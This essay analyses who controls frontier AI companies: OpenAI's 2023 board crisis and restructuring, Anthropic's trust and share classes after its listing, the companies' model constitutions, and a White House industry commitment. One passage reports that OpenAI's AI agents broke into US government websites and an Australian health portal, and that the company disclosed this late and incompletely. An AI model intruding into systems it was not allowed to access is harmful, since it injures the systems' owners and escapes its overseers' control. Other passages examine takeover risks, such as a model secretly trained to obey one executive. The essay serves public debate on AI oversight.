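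Within three days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If they had gone, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. A law firm later found that the previous board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

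The board's legal power was never in doubt, but the staff and Microsoft made it ruinous to use, much as Michels's party leaders got their way by threatening to resign. This doesn't settle who was right about Altman. A workforce that can reverse a bad decision by its board is a useful check, but only while the company needs its workforce. If AI did most of the research, a mass resignation would put little pressure on a board or a chief executive.

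### The bargain with two attorneys general

KTLA, a Los Angeles television station, traces OpenAI's restructuring to this episode. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025, after more than a year of review, Delaware's attorney general said she would not object to a revised plan.

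The plan turned the commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the corporation. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported, and employees and other investors held the rest. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, so investors who bought most of the shares still could not replace the board.

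The attorneys general attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, lists twenty concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. On safety and security, the company's directors must put the mission before shareholders' interests, and the foundation can stop the release of a model. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* adds that the foundation's directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior people must do so every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

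The nonprofit board of 2023 had no such regular supervision. The notice period also gives the attorneys general a chance to act before a change takes effect. The foundation is a weaker safeguard. When the restructuring closed, nearly all its directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise, and the settlement required only two foundation directors to be outside the company's board within a year. The foundation's directors also choose their own successors.

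Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman looks like such an attempt, but it was reversed in five days, which supports Weissman's argument more than it weakens it.

The foundation can stop a dangerous model only if it learns of the danger. Görgen recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. OpenAI knew by August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a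 public mailbox. It then published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has always been a public benefit corporation. Anthropic argued that this status was not enough, because it permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors. They can now elect four of the seven directors.

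The trust has five seats. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

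The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Its members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is chief executive. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq's rules normally require an independent committee, but exempt Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

Anthropic's trustees influence Claude only indirectly. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the company's listing documents give the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train the model.

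If one of the trust's four board seats falls vacant, the trust loses its majority until the trustees fill the seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October 2026, reported that one of these seats had been empty since May. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not, and under the charter of the time the chief executive could break most ties.

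### What the listing added

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company to investors, divides power among five classes of share.

| Class and holder | General shareholder votes | Directors it can elect | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: the trust | None | Four of seven | No |
| F: a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | The other three, if most founders agree | No |
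| A: the public, the founders and others | 49.9% | The other three, but only if most founders cannot agree | Yes |
| N: mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | None | Yes |
| E: employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None | No |

In a company with one vote per share, the owners of most of the shares can replace the whole board. Many technology companies instead give their founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, for example, so he alone can elect every director. Of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41 per cent had more than one class of share, according to figures cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At Anthropic, neither the founders nor the public can elect a majority of the board.

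The founders still have far more power than their wealth alone would give them. Before the sale, each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, and their combined shares made up roughly a tenth of the company. Anthropic warned investors that they would generally be unable to change the result of any shareholder vote.

The founders' share has two limits. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders, so a split would let the public decide three of the seven seats. The share also lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. After that, KSL reports, directors will serve three-year terms, with only about a third up for election at a time, so no single vote could replace the whole board.

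Whether anyone can overrule the trust is the hardest question to answer. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, but did not publish the threshold. Days before the S-1 appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, complained that the trust's rules were still undisclosed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded after reading the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

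Some power to overrule the trustees is sensible, because without it five people who choose their own successors could keep control of a very powerful company forever. But Anthropic's founders hold half of the power to overrule them, and the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

If the trustees wanted to dismiss the chief executive, they would need all four of their directors to outvote the other three. Zinner notes that one of those four seats needs an additional approval to fill. Even if the vote succeeded, the founders could keep him on the board and ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trustees would have a good chance of succeeding only if they had persuaded much of the staff beforehand.

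### Rules the companies write for their models

A charter determines who controls a company, but not what its AI will do for those people. The companies cover that in separate documents, which they use to train their models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that discusses seizures of power at length. Anthropic asked Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even if the request came from Anthropic, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might once have refused to take part.

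The constitution accepts some pursuit of power as legitimate, such as businesses competing for customers and politicians for votes. It suggests three tests of legitimacy: whether someone is gaining power through a process widely recognised as fair, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of the law; whether the power will remain subject to checks such as courts and elections; and whether the person is acting openly. Most of this is guidance for Claude's judgement, but the constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions includes helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy.

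OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. In its 2018 charter, the company had also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". These promises mainly concern the company's own conduct, and the Model Spec gives the model much less guidance on what to do if OpenAI breaks them.

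Each company can rewrite its own document, and neither needs the consent of users, a court or a legislature. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is not supposed to resist when the company retrains it or shuts it down through its official procedures. If the constitution works as intended, Claude would refuse an executive who secretly asked for help taking over the government. But if Anthropic officially deleted the prohibition on giving such help and trained a new version without it, the existing Claude would not be supposed to stop the company.

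Anthropic chose this deliberately, because nobody can yet verify that a model has good values, and a model that resisted changes would preserve any mistake in its training. Patell and Guest's permanent guarantees raised the same problem. As a result, Claude's refusal protects people against a rogue executive, but only those who control Anthropic's official procedures can protect people against the company itself.

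The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Someone planning to seize power from within would presumably prefer a model without the prohibition. Cotra suggests a legal duty to train every model to obey the law. The company would at least be unable to change that rule.

### The promise at the White House

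On 29 September 2026 about twenty technology executives and investors had lunch with President Trump at the White House. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At the lunch, the executives and Trump signed the "morally binding" commitment.

Görgen reports that, in the excerpt the White House released, the document encourages companies to put internal controls on model training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Zuckerberg explained that this committee would be each company's own board.

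The same promise would therefore add least at a company where one person already controls the board. Suppose an auditor discovered that a chief executive had secretly trained a model to obey him. The auditor would report to a board whose directors are mostly chosen by the trust at Anthropic, appointed by the foundation at OpenAI, and elected and removable by Zuckerberg at Meta.

Görgen, a critic of the agreement, objects that no public authority enforces it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" but did not say what they would be. Trump suggested a committee of ten to oversee the industry, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do.

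OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a self-regulatory body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would decide how companies should report incidents. OpenAI's handling of the Australian intrusion is a strong argument against letting companies write those rules for themselves.

### How the arrangements compare

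The table applies the three tests of correctability to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can remove the leaders | Who can change the rules | Who can find out that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | OpenAI, under the eye of two attorneys general | The foundation and the attorneys general, if OpenAI tells them |
| Anthropic | The trust's four directors, if they vote together | The founders and employees can overrule the trust | The directors, and outside evaluators on Anthropic's terms |
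| Model constitutions | Nobody | The company that wrote them | Anyone can read them, but only the company can fully inspect the training |
| White House commitment | Nobody | The signatories | An auditor, who tells the company's own board |

The companies defend their charters mainly as protection from investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale to explain why in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered far more for Twitter than the company's advisers thought it was worth, so its directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other considerations.

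Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so without special shares outside investors could easily have outvoted him. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes, which reduces their financial reason to put profit first. At OpenAI, board chair Bret Taylor says the nonprofit remains in control.

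Critics reply that protecting leaders from investors does not make them answerable to anyone else. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, warns that a handful of people, responsible mainly to themselves and their shareholders, now make the most important decisions about AI. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide what counts as benefiting humanity, which is much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly, for instance if Chinese competitors win customers by offering models with fewer restrictions.

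The companies' defence is convincing about investors, since neither OpenAI's shareholders nor Anthropic's can now take over the board. It is much less convincing about the danger of leaders misusing their power. Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the public, to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Because OpenAI began as a charity, two elected attorneys general can also take it to court over the promises it made them. Anthropic was never a charity and has no similar agreement with any attorney general.
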